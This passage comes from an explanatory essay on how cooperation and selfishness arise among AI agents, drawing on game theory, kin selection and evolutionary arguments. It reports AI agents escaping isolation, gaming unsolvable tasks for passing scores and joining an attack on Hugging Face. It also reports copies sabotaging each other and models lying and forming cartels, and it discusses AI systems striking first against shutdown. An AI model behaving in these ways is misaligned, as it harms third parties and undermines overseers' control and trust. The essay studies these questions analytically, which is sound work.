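Sharing can still benefit agents that always want more, as long as each extra unit of a resource helps them less than the last. For example, an agent's first 1,000 units of computing might raise its chance of finishing its task from zero to 80 per cent, and the next 1,000 might raise it to 90 per cent. If an agent with 2,000 units gives half to an agent with none, its own chance falls by 10 percentage points and the other's rises by 80, so the recipient's gain (b) is eight times the giver's loss (c). If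 every unit were equally useful, b would equal c and the agents would gain nothing by exchanging favours.

### Making the agent pay

So far, the agent that chose to cooperate has also borne any loss from doing so. With AI agents, one party may make that choice while another bears the loss. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated this in groups of five. Each member can put one unit into a pool, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally among the group. If r is 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of its unit, so it loses 0.4 while each of the others gains 0.6. A contributor avoids a loss only if r is at least 5.

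Hintze and Adami modelled people as players whose tendency to contribute evolved according to their payoffs. They replaced some of each player's four neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies.

Agents that always contributed had no effect on what the players did, because a player's own unit still returned 0.6 however many other units were in the pool. When the players could set the agents' policy, they evolved to keep their own units and make the agents contribute. With r at 3, each contributing agent adds 0.6 to the player's payoff, and the player gives up nothing.

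That result depends on contributions being deducted from the agents' own payoffs, with no player owning the agents or losing what they spend. A player that lost one unit for each agent's contribution would get only 0.6 back and would set its agents to defect. The model therefore applies best where a third party bears the loss. Hintze and Adami give the example of a driver who programs a self-driving car to let them merge from a slip road. The driver loses nothing when the car waits, but anyone inside it loses time.

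In the third policy, the agents copied the player at the centre of the group. If a share m of the neighbours are such agents, a player that contributes can expect 4m additional contributions, so contributing is worthwhile when

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4m).

When half the neighbours copy, r only has to be about 1.67. The agents work like tit for tat but don't need a second round, because they know the player's tendency before they act.

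Press coverage made these findings sound broader than they are. No humans took part, and the simulated players contributed because contributing had become profitable, not because they had become less greedy. *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), an article from Michigan State University, nevertheless describes the AI agents as overriding natural human greed. In the model, letting people control the agents left the players' own behaviour unchanged and increased total contributions, but The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* says it backfired. That article does mention an important limitation, which is that the agents observe the players perfectly.

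### Copies and relatives

The condition for the copying agents is also the condition under which natural selection would favour contributing among relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness multiplied by b, the receiver's gain, exceeds c, the giver's loss. Relatedness measures how much more likely the receiver is than a random member of the population to carry the giver's version of a gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for identical twins. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, the gain counts as 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 against a loss of 1, and a gene for doing so can spread. In the public-goods game, a contributor loses 1 − r/5 and the others gain 4r/5 between them. Substituting m for relatedness in Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold for r as before.

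Hamilton's rule works because help produces more carriers of the gene. Helping another copy of a commercial language model doesn't usually produce more copies, because their number depends on how many customers pay for the model. Identical weights alone therefore don't justify setting the copies' relatedness at 1 and expecting them to help each other whenever b is greater than c. Relatedness is also relative to the population. If every agent in a market is a copy of the same model, no rival model loses ground when one copy helps another.

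An agent's choices depend more directly on its goals. If it values a point for another agent at a fraction g of a point for itself, it should help when gb > c, where b is the other agent's gain and c is its own loss. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but g can have any value, whatever the agents' weights. Two copies working towards the same goal have a g of 1. Copies with unrelated tasks may have a g of 0, and g is negative if one can succeed only when the other fails. It was negative for the copies of Claude that had to rewrite one program in different languages, and many sabotaged each other.

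### Agents that gave up their own runs

A cyber-security test at OpenAI in July 2026 produced the opposite behaviour. The company ran thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

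About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they didn't all share the same weights, but they did share an objective. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and they were looking for a general method of getting a passing score anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others.

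Several of these agents gave up very little, and if c is close to zero, giving something up barely counts as cooperation. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and some volunteers thought they had already ruined their own scores. One of these volunteers judged its own utility to be near zero and the sacrifice therefore rational. But it still had a very large budget left, worried about forfeiting its chance, and agreed only after others pressed it. Another agent, which still expected to pass, compared the value of the information with the risk to its own task and dropped the experiment.

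The group was so large that even slight concern for others could have been enough. Suppose an agent gives up a 5 per cent chance of passing, and what the others learn raises the chances of 300 of them by one percentage point each. The group loses 0.05 expected passes and gains 3. An agent would accept this if it valued another's success at a sixtieth of its own.

Direct reciprocity can't explain even that much concern, because nobody can repay an agent whose run is over. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because their developers trained them to be agreeable. They may have picked up patterns of solidarity from human writing, or they may have learned the behavior in training that rewarded groups.

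The third idea has some support. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part in making them defer to others. Rewarding a group's total score could also teach sacrifice. If five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of success, and one gives up its own chance to double the others', the expected total rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Training on that total would reinforce the sacrifice, and the habit might persist in a test that scored each agent separately. In that case, the developers would have trained the agents to care about the group, perhaps without intending to.

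This explanation is still uncertain, partly because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the agents' training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look better than it was. Comparing this incident with the fights on Anthropic's server also does not isolate the effect of goals, because the companies, models and tasks all differed. A cleaner experiment would let copies of one model exchange messages and vary only whether their tasks were compatible.

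### What competition rewards

If training can produce self-sacrifice, it can also produce agents that put themselves first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems, meaning systems whose behaviour furthers their own spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that fear falling behind to give more control to whichever systems get results, which he thinks favours systems that deceive people and gain power.

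He also doubts that the usual mechanisms of cooperation would protect people. AI systems may have more in common with each other than with people, so anything like kin selection would favour other AI systems. Reciprocity would protect people only as long as they had something to offer.

The main objection is that developers choose which traits to train for, much as breeders chose friendly dogs, and can remove traits they don't want. Anthropic linked its models' lying and price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena to business training and to training against hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, though "disappeared" may be too strong, since Opus 4.8 formed cartels in Andon Labs' other simulations. The case also partly supports Hendrycks, since companies have a good commercial reason to want agents that competitors can't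 cheat.

If selfish agents multiplied 10 per cent faster than others in each generation, they would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. To make their share shrink instead, developers would have to find and remove more than one selfish agent in eleven each generation. That seems achievable, but the agents that survive will be the hardest to detect, so developers would have to keep improving their tests to maintain that rate.

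Developers also have reasons to select for some kinds of cooperation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train copies to coordinate because many tasks go faster in parallel. A research tool in which several copies of Claude worked together did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test. This gives developers a reason to train agents to cooperate with teammates, but Epoch AI leaves open how agents from different laboratories with competing interests will treat one another. A company might well profit most from agents that help each other and exploit other companies' agents.

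Copying also changes the pace of selection. In the evolutionary models, a new strategy starts with one player and has to spread. A developer can replace every copy of a model in a day, so an update could establish cooperation without the first cooperators having to survive among defectors, and another update could end it just as quickly. Anderson warns of a related danger, that something in a shared environment could make many copies misbehave at once, even if none had planned it.

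### Partners who cannot resist

Reciprocity also requires that each side be able to withhold something the other wants. In his *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would have no duties of justice towards them and they would have no property rights against us.

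People who control AI agents have much of this power today. Someone who cheats an agent can restore it from a file saved beforehand, so it doesn't remember being cheated. That sets q to 0, so wq can't reach c/b whatever the value of w. Any restraint has to come from kindness, the law or someone else who is watching. The same reasoning would apply to people if AI systems became so powerful that nothing people did could affect them.

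In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If people can shut down or retrain such a system whenever they like, and the system can harm people, the two sides may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking first whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue when someone breaks them. The two sides could then make many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones.

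Suppose each round of trade is worth 3 points to each side and w is 0.95. The whole relationship is then worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 points to each side. If striking first brings a one-time gain of 40 points and ends all trade, neither side should strike. If a system becomes able to seize 100 points, the prospect of trade is no longer enough to deter it. The proposal therefore works best while each side can hurt the other but neither can take everything.

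Trade with people may also become less valuable to AI systems as they improve. A worker whose time is limited gains by leaving to others the jobs where their own advantage is smallest, even if they are better at every job. A system that can copy itself might instead run another copy for less than a person would need to live on.

Property rights would also let an agent put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats, so a partner could deal with it even if the two never meet again. But the rights would have to include some protection against tampering, because a contract does little for an agent if the other party can restore the agent to its state from the day before it signed. Courts would also need to decide what happens when an agent in debt makes a copy of itself. If the copy starts without the debt, copying gives the agent another way to get a new name without penalty.
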